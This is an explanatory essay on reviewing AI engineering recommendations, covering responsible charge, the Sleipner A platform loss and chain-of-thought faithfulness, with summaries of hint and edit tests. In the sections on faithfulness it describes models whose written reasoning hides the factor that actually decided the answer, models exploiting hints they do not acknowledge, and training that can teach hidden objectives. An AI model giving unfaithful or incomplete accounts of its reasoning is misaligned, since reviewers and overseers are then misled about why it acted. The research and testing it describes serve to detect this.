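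Software that fails this criterion loses the exemption but isn't banned. Its developer may have to show the regulator that it is safe and effective. An engineering organisation can apply the same distinction. If its engineers can't review a system's individual recommendations, the organisation needs evidence about the system as a whole, such as tests on past projects, and limits on where people may use it.

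Engineers can also ask for more than the FDA does, because they can often calculate the voltage drop or the stress for the specific case. A doctor cannot calculate from first principles whether a drug will work for a patient, so medical recommendations are usually based on studies of other people. When an engineer can do the calculation, a description of how the system was validated is a poor substitute for the inputs and the formula.

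### Responsible charge

In the United States, an engineer who seals a document takes professional responsibility for it. State licensing laws generally allow engineers to seal a document only if they were in responsible charge of the work. The model law for state licensing boards defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets responsible charge strictly. Under its position statement, the engineer must take part from conception to completion. Reviewing documents someone else prepared, without involvement in the design, does not qualify.

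NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the principle to AI in Case 24-02. An engineer used AI-assisted drafting software to produce plans for a client's groundwater infrastructure and gave them only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not consider using such software unethical in itself. The American Society of Civil Engineers likewise holds that AI cannot be accountable for engineering work or replace a licensed engineer's judgement.

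Pradas-Gómez and colleagues derive similar duties from the AI policies of aerospace and automotive certification bodies. The engineer reviews the agent's plan, supervises its work and validates the results, and the agent's autonomy does not extend to engineering judgement.

Responsible charge therefore requires more than reviewability. The medical criterion requires only that the professional can examine the basis of a finished recommendation. An engineer who receives a finished, fully reviewable cable schedule may still not have been in responsible charge of it. They come closer if they set the voltage-drop limit, choose the cable routes and approve the method before the system runs. This also makes the review easier, because an engineer who has chosen the routes already knows roughly how long the cables should be.

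### The Sleipner A platform

In 1991, the concrete base of a Norwegian gas platform sank because its designers had accepted a wrong computer analysis. Norwegian Contractors was building the base for the state oil company Statoil. On 23 August, workers were submerging the floating base in a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for mounting the deck. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) recounts that the 22 people on board heard a bang and that water rushed into one of the shafts. Everyone got off, and the base capsized and sank within 18 minutes. SINTEF, the Norwegian research organisation that investigated the loss for Statoil, put the total cost at about $700 million.

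The base was a cluster of concrete cylinders, each 12 metres across. The triangular spaces where the cylinders met, called tricells, were open to the sea at the top. As the base went down, the water in the tricells pressed harder on the walls of the shafts.

The design team had calculated the forces in these walls with the finite element method, which divides a structure into small blocks and computes the forces at a limited number of points. Their calculation underestimated shear, the force that tends to slide one part of a wall past the next, by 47% according to SINTEF and about 43% according to Wackers. The real shear was therefore between 1.75 and 1.9 times the calculated value.

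The wall that failed had no stirrups, steel ties that help concrete resist shear, because the analysis had not shown a need for them. Its steel bars with T-shaped heads were also too short. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, the tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued higher up the wall or these bars had been about half a metre longer. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) attributes the loss to two simultaneous errors, one in the analysis and one in the reinforcement.

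The evidence for this explanation is good. The contractor and Statoil investigated separately and reached the same main conclusion. SINTEF repeated the calculation with different software and obtained much higher forces. Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the contractor also commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections of the structure, which confirmed the cause.

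An engineer could have found the error in the analysis without a computer. *NBC Number 06 (April 2016)* (2016), an exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, uses the tricell as an example of a structure in which an engineer can predict the size of a shear force. The check relies on equilibrium, which requires the supports of a wall to together carry the whole load on it. Forces in finite element results often balance only approximately, so NAFEMS lists hand calculation as one technique for obtaining forces that do balance.

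This example of the check uses round numbers rather than Sleipner's. Suppose a wall spans 4 metres between its supports and must resist the pressure of 60 metres of seawater, about 600 kN/m². Each metre of the wall's height carries 2,400 kN, so by symmetry each support takes 1,200 kN. If the program reports only 640 kN at each support, 47% too low, the supports together carry 1,280 kN. The other 1,120 kN is missing, so the program's result must be wrong.

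### Why nobody caught the error

The project did have formal reviews. Norwegian regulations required an independent third party to take part in quality assurance, and Statoil hired the engineering company Veritec for this. But according to Wackers, Veritec was to review only the documents Statoil selected, and Statoil issued a separate order for each selection. Statoil also wanted its own staff to spend fewer hours on quality assurance than they had on earlier platforms, and made the contractor responsible for more of it.

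Veritec had carried out this analysis for earlier platforms. For Sleipner A, the contractor did the work in-house for the first time, using different software. It chose this approach because its engineers knew that software well and expected more problems from Veritec's new version. They also estimated that the work would take half the time quoted in an outside offer.

People still disagree about how visible the error was. A professor of marine engineering told Wackers that any second-year student checking the results with a slide rule would have seen that they were wrong. Wackers accepts the technical explanation but argues that there was no error from the point of view of the people doing the work. They followed accepted practice and used their judgement where the rules allowed it. Investigators identified the error only once they knew the platform had sunk.

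Wackers persuasively explains why a team could read through the output and find nothing wrong, since one low shear value among a great many looks like any other number. But his account also shows that a reviewer should have looked at the tricell corners, which engineers had regarded as critical since those of an earlier platform, Statfjord A, cracked in the 1970s. An equilibrium check there was feasible and justified, but the project's procedures did not ensure that anyone independent would do it.

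An AI agent running the same analysis on the same model would have produced the same shear value, and the equilibrium check would still have been necessary even with a complete execution log.

### Testing the definition on hard cases

Suppose a system produces a correct 400-page reasoning trace for a bridge design. Reading it at two minutes a page takes more than 13 hours, so the recommendation is not reviewable if the reviewer has only an afternoon. Sampling doesn't solve the problem, because if a trace of that length had a fatal error on a single page, a reviewer who read 40 pages at random would have only a 10% chance of seeing it.

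A shorter document can make the same design reviewable if it includes the few results the design depends on and enough information to check each one separately. For the bridge, these might be the total load, the reactions at the supports and the stress at the most heavily loaded section. The reviewer should also choose some of the checks, because a system that missed a load case will also leave it out of its summary.

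When a validated numerical model gives no reasons for a prediction, an engineer can still check whether the validation covers the case at hand. Suppose a surrogate for a slow simulation predicts a stress of 182 N/mm² in a bracket, where the limit is 200 N/mm². In validation, 95% of its predictions were within 5% of the simulation, so the stress is probably below 192 N/mm², provided the bracket resembles those in the validation set. If the bracket is 2 mm thick and the set covered only brackets from 3 to 8 mm, the 5% figure does not apply.

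The engineer can check whether the model suits this bracket, but its output gives no reasons for the predicted stress of 182 N/mm². Accepting the prediction may still be reasonable, as it is with readings from many laboratory instruments, but the engineer is then relying on the model's track record. The recommendation becomes fully reviewable if the engineer can run the slow simulation on this bracket or estimate the stress by hand.

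A machine-checked proof can be reviewable even if no one can follow it. Suppose an AI system writes a proof of 200,000 steps that a controller never opens a valve beyond 80%. A proof checker, which is a small, separate program, confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. The engineer doesn't need to read the steps, because the checker is independent of the system that wrote them. But the checker can't establish that the proof describes the real valve, so the engineer has to read the statement that was proved and its assumptions, for example that the pressure sensor never reads more than 2% low. If these fit on a page and the engineer can compare them with the plant, the recommendation is reviewable. A statement that runs to hundreds of pages would be too long to compare this way.

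The last case is the explicit rule base that engineers call a black box even though they can inspect every rule. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues note that the people who develop such systems in industry are typically not the engineers who use them for analysis. When the system fails because a built-in assumption no longer holds, the users find it hard to diagnose the cause. Their complaint is therefore fair, although it concerns reviewability rather than transparency.

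A rule-based system can do better by listing only the rules that determined the recommendation, with the values that triggered them. The FDA similarly suggests that medical software make clear how its logic applied to the individual patient. For the heat pump circuit, the list might contain the 22 A on the nameplate, the temperature column for the terminals and the resulting wire size. An electrician could check this list in a minute, but would still have to know the Code to notice a missing rule.

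## Whether the stated reasons are the real causes

An engineer can check every line of a recommendation and still not know why the system made it. Suppose an engineer needs a steel beam that spans 6 metres and carries 15 kN per metre, and that may deflect by at most 1/360 of its span, or 16.7 mm. While describing the job to a language model, the engineer mentions a preference for the IPE 330. (IPE is a European range of standard I-shaped beams, and the number is the depth in millimetres.) The system recommends an IPE 330 for these reasons:

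1. The deflection limit is 16.7 mm.
2. An IPE 270 deflects 20.8 mm, so it is not stiff enough.
3. An IPE 330 deflects 10.2 mm, so it is stiff enough.
4. The cost of an IPE 330 is reasonable for this span.
5. Therefore, use an IPE 330.

The deflections are correct for a beam that rests freely on two supports. They follow from the formula 5wL⁴/(384EI), where w is the load per metre, L the span, E the stiffness of steel and I a measure of how well the beam's shape resists bending.

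Now suppose that without the engineer's remark, the same system would have recommended an IPE 300. This size lies between the other two, deflects 14.4 mm and weighs 14% less than the IPE 330. The remark therefore decided which beam the system recommended, but only deflection and cost appear in the stated reasoning. On a real job, the engineer would see only the five lines and couldn't tell from them that the remark had changed the recommendation.

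### Faithful, plausible and coherent

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. The stated reasoning for a recommendation is faithful if it correctly reports what caused the system to make that recommendation. The five lines about the beam are plausible but not faithful.

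A system's stated reasons may not be the real causes of its decisions. For example, developers can train a separate text generator on explanations written by people and attach it to a model that makes decisions. The generator learns to imitate those explanations, but nothing ties its text to how the model reached its decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against asking people to judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. A senior engineer who reads and approves the five lines has judged whether they are convincing, and perhaps whether they are sound, but not whether they are faithful.

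Even an explanation that helps people make better decisions can be unfaithful. In another of their examples, an invented system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with the model's output.

Faithfulness is also separate from logical coherence, as four versions of the beam recommendation show.

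| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | The reasoning compares all three sizes and picks the IPE 300 as the lightest that passes, and this comparison did determine the choice | The reasoning cites deflection and cost for the IPE 330, but the engineer's remark decided between the sizes |
| **Incoherent** | The reasoning gives 20.8 mm for the IPE 270 and a limit of 16.7 mm, concludes that the beam passes, and this slip led the system to recommend it | The reasoning gives the deflection of the IPE 300 as 41.4 mm, then uses 14.4 mm in the next line without comment and recommends the beam |

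Whether an explanation can be incoherent but faithful depends on the definition of faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) required a faithful explanation to be procedurally correct as well as accurate about the model's decision process, which would rule this case out. The 2026 revision no longer strictly requires correct reasoning, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. It still lists correct reasoning among its jointly necessary criteria, so the change is incomplete. Treating correctness and faithfulness as separate properties is more useful in engineering, because a faithful report of a mistake shows the engineer what to correct.

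The incoherent and unfaithful case is modelled on a pattern that Barez and colleagues call silent error correction. In their example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in a later step without mentioning the change. The 13 must have come from a computation that the text does not show.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation is an approximation that loses information, so they expect no method to be strictly faithful and ask whether it is faithful enough for its purpose. The five lines about the beam leave out nearly everything that happened inside the model. No engineer would want all of it, but the lines should have included the one factor that decided between two sizes.

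### What it takes for a reason to be a cause

A stated reason is faithful if changing the fact it cites would change the output as the reason implies, and if no unmentioned factor does comparable work. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, illustrate the first condition with a loan. If a bank's system refuses a loan because the applicant has no collateral, and the applicant then produces collateral, the system should reverse its decision. (They call this property soundness, a different use of the word from "valid with true premises".)

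Each possible cause of the beam recommendation needs its own change:

- **Deflection:** At 25 kN per metre, an IPE 330 would deflect 17.1 mm and fail. If the system then recommends an IPE 360, the deflection reason did some work.
- **Cost:** Suppose the supplier doubles the price of the IPE 330 only. If the system still recommends this beam and still calls its cost reasonable, the cost reason probably did no work.
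- **The engineer's remark:** Without it, the system recommends an IPE 300. The remark did work that the stated reasoning does not mention.

The reasoning can therefore mislead by citing a reason that didn't affect the recommendation, such as cost, or by omitting one that did, such as the remark. An engineer misled about cost may skip a price comparison, believing the system has made one. An engineer who doesn't know the remark had an effect may take the recommendation as independent support for the IPE 330.

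Testing the reasons a system names is easier than finding the ones it leaves out. Pres and colleagues describe a test that changes the factors the chain of thought presented as decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The deflection reason could pass this test, but the test wouldn't change the remark, because the chain of thought doesn't mention it. Someone has to guess what an omitted cause might be before they can test it.

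Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, count reasoning as faithful if it lets a reader predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question, a criterion that covers both failures. They insert cues, such as a professor's supposed opinion, into questions and reward a model when its reasoning mentions a cue that changed its answer and doesn't attribute to a cue an influence it didn't have. Someone who read the five lines would wrongly predict that deleting the engineer's remark makes no difference to the answer.

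The model's reasons can meet this criterion without being good. Hase and Potts accept that a model may keep deferring to the professor as long as its reasoning shows this. Similarly, "You prefer the IPE 330, and it passes the deflection check" would be a faithful reason, and the engineer could decide how much weight to give it.

### Necessary and sufficient steps

A step in the reasoning is *necessary* if the output would have been different without it. It is *sufficient* if it would have produced the same output even if the other steps were different. Line 2, about the IPE 270, is probably not necessary, because the system would still recommend an IPE 330 if someone deleted it. Line 5 is probably sufficient, because the model only has to copy the size into its answer. But a sufficient step is not always informative, and line 5 gives no reason for the choice.

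In *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers made an agent accept a premise denying that humans cause global warming, and the agent still reached practically the same final answer as before. They conclude that its reasoning was a justification after the fact.

That conclusion may be too strong in general, because a system can use a reason without needing it. Suppose a vibration limit also rules out the IPE 270. Deleting either the deflection check or the vibration check would leave the recommendation unchanged, even if the system used both. Barez and colleagues describe similar redundancy inside language models, which can reach the same answer by several routes at once. A model may use the step "144 = 12 × 12" to find the square root of 144, but still answer 12 from memory when someone removes the step.

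Most tests ask whether a model's whole response is faithful, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out, and do not examine the function of individual steps. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define three conditions at the level of the whole response, for a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A:

| Condition | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
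| Sufficiency | H(A \| C) is low | Someone who knows the chain of thought has little doubt about the answer |
| Completeness | I(P; A \| C) ≈ 0 | Once the chain of thought is known, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer |
| Necessity | A depends causally on C | Changing the chain of thought changes the answer |

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Together, the conditions are meant to rule out a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the chain of thought. Establishing necessity requires changing the chain of thought and observing the effect, so reading the text is not enough.

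Jia and colleagues call the three conditions logically independent, but the first limits the second:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) ≤ H(A | C)

If the chain of thought fully determines the answer, the prompt adds no further information about it, so a perfectly sufficient chain of thought is also complete in this sense.

If the system wrote the five lines as a chain of thought before its answer, they could meet all three conditions. Line 5 names the IPE 330, so the text determines the answer, and a model that takes its answer from line 5 depends on the text. But the engineer's remark had already influenced which sizes the model compared. Meeting the conditions shows that this influence passed through the chain of thought, but not that an engineer could find it there.

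### The case for ignoring causes

It is tempting to conclude that engineers should not care about any of this, because they can judge the argument itself. The case runs as follows:

1. A recommendation is acceptable if the design meets its requirements.
2. If an argument is valid and its premises are true, its conclusion is true, whatever produced the argument.
3. An engineer can check that the steps are valid and that the premises are true of the job.
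4. Therefore, an engineer can establish that a recommendation is acceptable without knowing what caused it.

Premise 2 is a fact of logic. An IPE 330 under this load deflects 10.2 mm whether the system chose it for its stiffness, for the engineer's sake or at random. For the same reason, an engineer can accept a machine-checked proof without knowing how the AI system found it.

Barez and colleagues do not fully accept this view, but they give a medical example that supports it. A model might copy a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but explain it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, yet it helps the doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. They object that such an explanation may also lead doctors to trust the system too much, and may hide systematic errors that only the real computation would reveal.

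The argument succeeds for the claim that an IPE 330 is stiff enough. It is weaker for the claim that the engineer should use one, because premise 3 requires the engineer to check everything the recommendation depends on.

### Where the engineer still relies on the system

The statement in line 4 that the cost is reasonable is a judgement. If the system would call the cost reasonable for any beam the engineer mentioned, line 4 contains no information about cost. The engineer may still treat it as a second opinion. A checker who sees both the engineer's choice and the system's analysis may count two opinions in favour of the IPE 330 when there was only one.

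A defender of the argument can answer that the system should give prices instead of a judgement. That works for choosing a beam, but engineering also involves judgements that nobody can fully reduce to figures, such as whether three boreholes are enough to characterise the ground under a building. A reviewer who lacks the time or experience to form an independent view gives some weight to the system's judgement. The weight it deserves depends on whether that judgement came from the borehole evidence or from the client's known wish to save money.

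An option the system left out is harder to notice than a weak judgement. Nothing in the five lines is false, but none of them mentions the IPE 300. A reviewer who checks only what is written will therefore not see that the IPE 330 uses 41 kg more steel per beam than the IPE 300, or about 8.3 tonnes more in a building with 200 beams.

This is also a failure of completeness, and engineers can sometimes fix it without investigating causes. A short program can test every size in the IPE range and find the lightest that passes. But no program can list every possible floor layout, including those that need no beam in this position. When the options can't all be listed, a faithful statement that the system started from the engineer's preference would help, because the reviewer would then know to look for alternatives.

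Finally, checking one argument gives little evidence about whether the next recommendation will be sound. Engineers who have checked ten beams and found no errors tend to look less closely at the eleventh. If the system chose those ten beams based on deflection, its record is some evidence that it will also choose well when the load changes. But if it followed the engineer's preferences, the record mainly shows that this engineer prefers beams that are stiff enough. The system may then recommend an IPE 270 to a less experienced colleague who mentions one, even if that beam would deflect too much.

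Knowing the real cause also helps engineers fix faults. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the chain of thought reports that there are no obstacles. Engineers who believed this account would look for a failure to detect the cyclist and leave the classification error in place.

An organisation can also use tests of past performance, rather than the stated reasons, to decide how far to trust the next recommendation. As with a validated surrogate, this works only for cases like those tested. Faithful reasons would help an engineer recognise when a new case differs in a way that matters.

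Faithfulness is therefore unnecessary for any claim the engineer has fully and independently checked. It matters more as the engineer relies more on the system's judgement, its search for options or its past successes.

### Explanation or scratchpad

Researchers disagree about how far a chain of thought can meet this need. Barez and colleagues argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. One reason they give is that a language model computes along many paths in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences, so the text can describe at most part of the computation. Their evidence for this comes largely from smaller models.

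They also argue that people overlook the problem. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods and found that 21.7% relied on the chain of thought as a true account of the model's computation, either in their methods or in their safety arguments. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so. They recommend testing faithfulness and reporting the results alongside any claim that a chain of thought is faithful, while continuing to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring.

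METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, treats a chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks with many steps, rather than as a story about the model's reasoning (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025). If a model cannot do a task without the scratchpad, the text should contain traces of how the model did it.

METR tested this with maths problems that the models could not solve, each with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others required a calculation. Under METR's relaxed definition, a chain of thought was faithful if it acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. When the clue was too complex to use without a chain of thought, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs. METR used a special prompt that made the models use the clues reliably, but the prompt may also have made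 them mention the clues more often.

A preference for the IPE 330 resembles METR's simplest clues, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. Every tested model could use these clues without writing anything down, and the chains of thought often failed to acknowledge them. METR's result therefore offers reassurance about long calculations but little about passing remarks.

METR also found that another model could read the chain of thought and detect about 99% of the cases where the first model had used a clue, even a simple one. A model that could not solve METR's maths problems had no genuine solution to show. Detection may be harder with the beam, because a language model can correctly calculate the deflection of an IPE 330 whatever made it consider that size.

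The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. METR agrees that nobody should take a chain of thought at face value, and Barez and colleagues accept in their 2026 version that the text can be part of the computation on complex tasks, so faithfulness needs testing task by task. They mainly have different uses in mind. METR's evidence supports reading the chain of thought to monitor an agent, for example to check whether it cheated on a long task. Barez and colleagues' warning applies when an engineer wants an explanation of why the system chose a particular beam.

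Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply more directly in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that tests based on unmentioned hints mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness, because any short account must leave things out. When they sampled many chains of thought for the same question, some models became much more likely to mention a professor's hint at least once. They take this as a sign that the earlier omissions were partly due to compression. Extra samples hardly increased mentions of hints hidden in metadata or visual marks.

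Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through the chain of thought even when the text never mentions it. In the beam example, the remark might lead the model to leave the IPE 300 out of its comparison and so recommend the IPE 330. The written steps would then be real causes of the recommendation, but they would omit the remark that changed the beam, whether we call that omission unfaithful or incomplete. The engineer receives only one response, so it helps little that another of sixteen samples would have mentioned the remark.

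People also give reasons for choices they made on other grounds. An engineer who picked the IPE 330 to please a colleague might cite deflection and cost too. Barez and colleagues give three reasons to expect more of a model anyway: people in critical fields face cross-examination against documents and licensing requirements, training can teach a model to hide its objectives, and researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways they may not inspect a person's mind. Cross-examination matters most in a design office. A checker can ask a colleague which other sizes they considered and hold them responsible for the answer. If the checker asks the language model, it generates another explanation, which may be no more faithful than the first.

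## Testing faithfulness by changing the inputs or the written reasoning

An engineer who suspects that a remark in the prompt decided the recommendation can delete the remark and run the system again. Researchers do something similar on a larger scale in hint tests, where they add a factor to the prompt, such as an expert's opinion. If the factor changes the answer, they check whether the stated reasoning mentions it. In edit tests, they keep the prompt the same, alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Neither test requires access to the model's internals.

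### Hint tests

A hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the answer in the hint.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it acknowledges the hint's influence.

The share in step 4 is the acknowledgement rate. It excludes cases where the answer stays the same, because there is no visible influence to report.

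Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased prompts, for example by suggesting an answer, and found that the models' explanations did not mention the bias even when it had changed the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training made a model exploit hints more often, its chain of thought still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

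*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions: 300 from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. For each question, Young picked a wrong option at random and made all the hints point to it. The text hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. In 69.7% of those runs, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the chain of thought showed that the answer depended on the hint.

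| Content of the hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

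The two hints with the lowest rates are also the most like everyday engineering work. Design prompts often mention what a senior engineer prefers or what the team chose last time, but rarely contain a stolen answer key.

Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. Two 32-billion-parameter models, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B, scored 81.0% and 56.3%.

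### An invented example with 100 pairs

The beam recommendation from the previous section shows how an engineer could run a hint test. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The engineer prepares 100 beam jobs with different spans and loads. For each job, they pick a size that passes the deflection check but is not the lightest that does. They run each job twice, and the only difference is that one run includes a sentence saying that they prefer this size.

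In 30 of the 100 pairs, the recommendation switches to the preferred size. The engineer reads the reasoning in those 30 cases and finds the preference given as a reason in 6 of them, so the acknowledgement rate is 6/30, or 20%.

Thirty cases leave a lot of uncertainty. A common way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion is the Wilson formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

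Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. With p = 0.2 and n = 30, the interval runs from about 10% to 37%, so the test cannot distinguish a system that acknowledges one remark in nine from one that acknowledges one in three. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side would require around 60 switches, or 200 pairs at the same switching rate.

Some of the 30 switches may also come from sampling alone and have nothing to do with the remark. To find out how many, the engineer runs all 100 jobs once more without the remark. Suppose that 8 of them switch to the preferred size anyway, although nobody has mentioned it. About 8 of the 30 switches are then probably due to chance, and the remark caused the other 22. There was no influence to acknowledge in the 8 chance cases, so counting them as omissions makes the system look less faithful than it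 is. If all 6 acknowledgements belong to the other 22 cases, the corrected rate is:

6 / (30 − 8) = 27%

This correction adds uncertainty because the 8 is also an estimate. Running each job more times reduces the uncertainty. If a size appears in one of ten runs without the remark and in nine of ten with it, the remark almost certainly caused the difference.

Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes the model choose the most probable token each time. This reduces how often answers change by chance between runs, but may not prevent it entirely when the model runs on an outside provider's servers. Young used this setting and ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the 10,276 changed answers may have changed by chance. These are probably a minority, because the model would have had to switch by chance to the one wrong option that the hint named.

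The pairs that did not switch are also useful, because in some of them the system will have recommended the preferred size even without the remark. If its reasoning then cites the preference as decisive, it reports an influence that probably wasn't there. A system that wrote "because you prefer it" every time would score 100% on the 30 switches but mislead the engineer in these cases.

### Thinking text and final answer

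Reasoning models produce a chain of thought and a final answer, and users may see only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases where the model had followed a hint in the same experiment. The comparison used keywords for each hint, such as "professor" for the expert's opinion.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
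| In both texts | 32.4% |
| Only in the final answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The final answers mentioned the hint in about a third of these cases, while the chains of thought mentioned it in about 88%. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. None of its 819 final answers contained a keyword, although 93% of its chains of thought did. For Qwen3.5-27B, 19.6% of cases had keywords in the chain of thought but not in the final answer.

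Keyword matching probably exaggerates the gap. The lists include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in any reasoning and are more likely to appear in a chain of thought because it is usually much longer. But accidental matches can't explain the whole gap. "Professor" rarely appears by chance in an answer about chemistry, and the expert's opinion still appeared only in the chain of thought in 38.7% of the cases where the model followed that opinion.

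An engineering team that can obtain the chain of thought should therefore keep it with the recommendation. In the beam example, the report might list only deflection and cost, while the engineer's preference appears in the chain of thought. Finding the preference there takes time, though, because the median length of a chain of thought in Young's experiment ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens across models.

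### Edit tests

Hint tests look for influences that the reasoning leaves out. Edit tests examine whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all. Lanham and colleagues (2023) introduced several kinds of edit in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Applied to the five lines about the IPE 330, they might look like this:

| Edit | Example | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
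| Cut the reasoning short | Keep only the deflection limit and the line on the IPE 270 | If the answer is still IPE 330, the model didn't need the later lines |
| Insert an error | Change the deflection of the IPE 330 from 10.2 to 20.2 mm | If the answer is still IPE 330, this figure did not decide it |
| Paraphrase | Give the same reasons in different words | If the answer changes, it depended on the wording as well as the meaning |
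| Use filler | Replace all five lines with dots | If the answer is still IPE 330, the model didn't need the content of the lines |

Lanham and colleagues found that the chain of thought influenced the answer much more on some tasks than on others. Later studies have tried to establish how this influence depends on the model and the task.

### Removing one sentence at a time

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports tests of 16 models on up to six tasks, including school maths, medical questions and judging whether a film review is positive. Most tests used between 133 and 500 examples. The researchers split each chain of thought into sentences, removed one, and gave the model the question and the rest. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. They also gave the model each sentence alone with the question. Sufficiency is the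 share of sentences that were enough for the model to give its original answer.

Removing a sentence made little difference for most general-purpose models. Necessity was 0.1% for GPT-5.4 on film reviews and 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on medical questions. It was much higher for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, at 88.3% on film reviews and 87.5% on maths.

The study also compared accuracy with and without a chain of thought. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the maths problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could write out its reasoning. Yet removing a single sentence from that reasoning changed its answer about 1% of the time. An engineer reviewing such reasoning could not tell which line the result depended on.

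A low necessity score on film reviews is hard to interpret because the model can still read the review and judge "terrible acting" again without reading the reasoning. When the researchers wrote reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, necessity rose to between 28% and 35% for three models that had scored low on ordinary reviews. Engineering recommendations often involve similar trade-offs, so they may depend more on the written steps than simple classifications do.

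Low necessity can also result from redundancy, as when two separate checks rule out the same beam. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation for GPT-5.4, arguing that a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer. But their formula gives 1,000 as the maximum number of routes. Two complete routes would be enough to produce low necessity, because removing a sentence from one leaves the other intact.

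The high scores are doubtful for a different reason. On film reviews, o4-mini's sufficiency was only 1.6%. A model that guessed between "positive" and "negative" would match its original answer about half the time, so this suggests that the software often failed to find an answer in the response. If it counted missing answers as changed ones, it would also have inflated necessity. Such errors can be large. On a news classification task, an early version of the software misread Claude's answers and gave a necessity of 73%, which fell to 3.5% after the researchers corrected it.

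The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which rewards a model for solving problems, makes models use their steps. DeepSeek-R1's necessity score of over 90% on maths supports this, but the o4-mini results are weaker evidence than they appear.

### Inserting errors into easy and hard tasks

When a sentence is removed, the model can work out what it said from the question. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) instead replaced a step with a wrong one, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. In the beam example, the model would have to continue from the false statement that an IPE 330 deflects 20.2 mm. It might ignore the figure and recommend the IPE 330 anyway, or point out the error and correct it. The test would show that the error affected the recommendation only if the model accepted the figure and moved up to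 an IPE 360.

The researchers tested three small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. The main experiment produced 21,238 continuations from Google's Gemma-2-9B. The harder the task was for Gemma, the more often the inserted error led to a wrong answer.

| Task | Gemma's normal accuracy | Inserted error led to a wrong answer |
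|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

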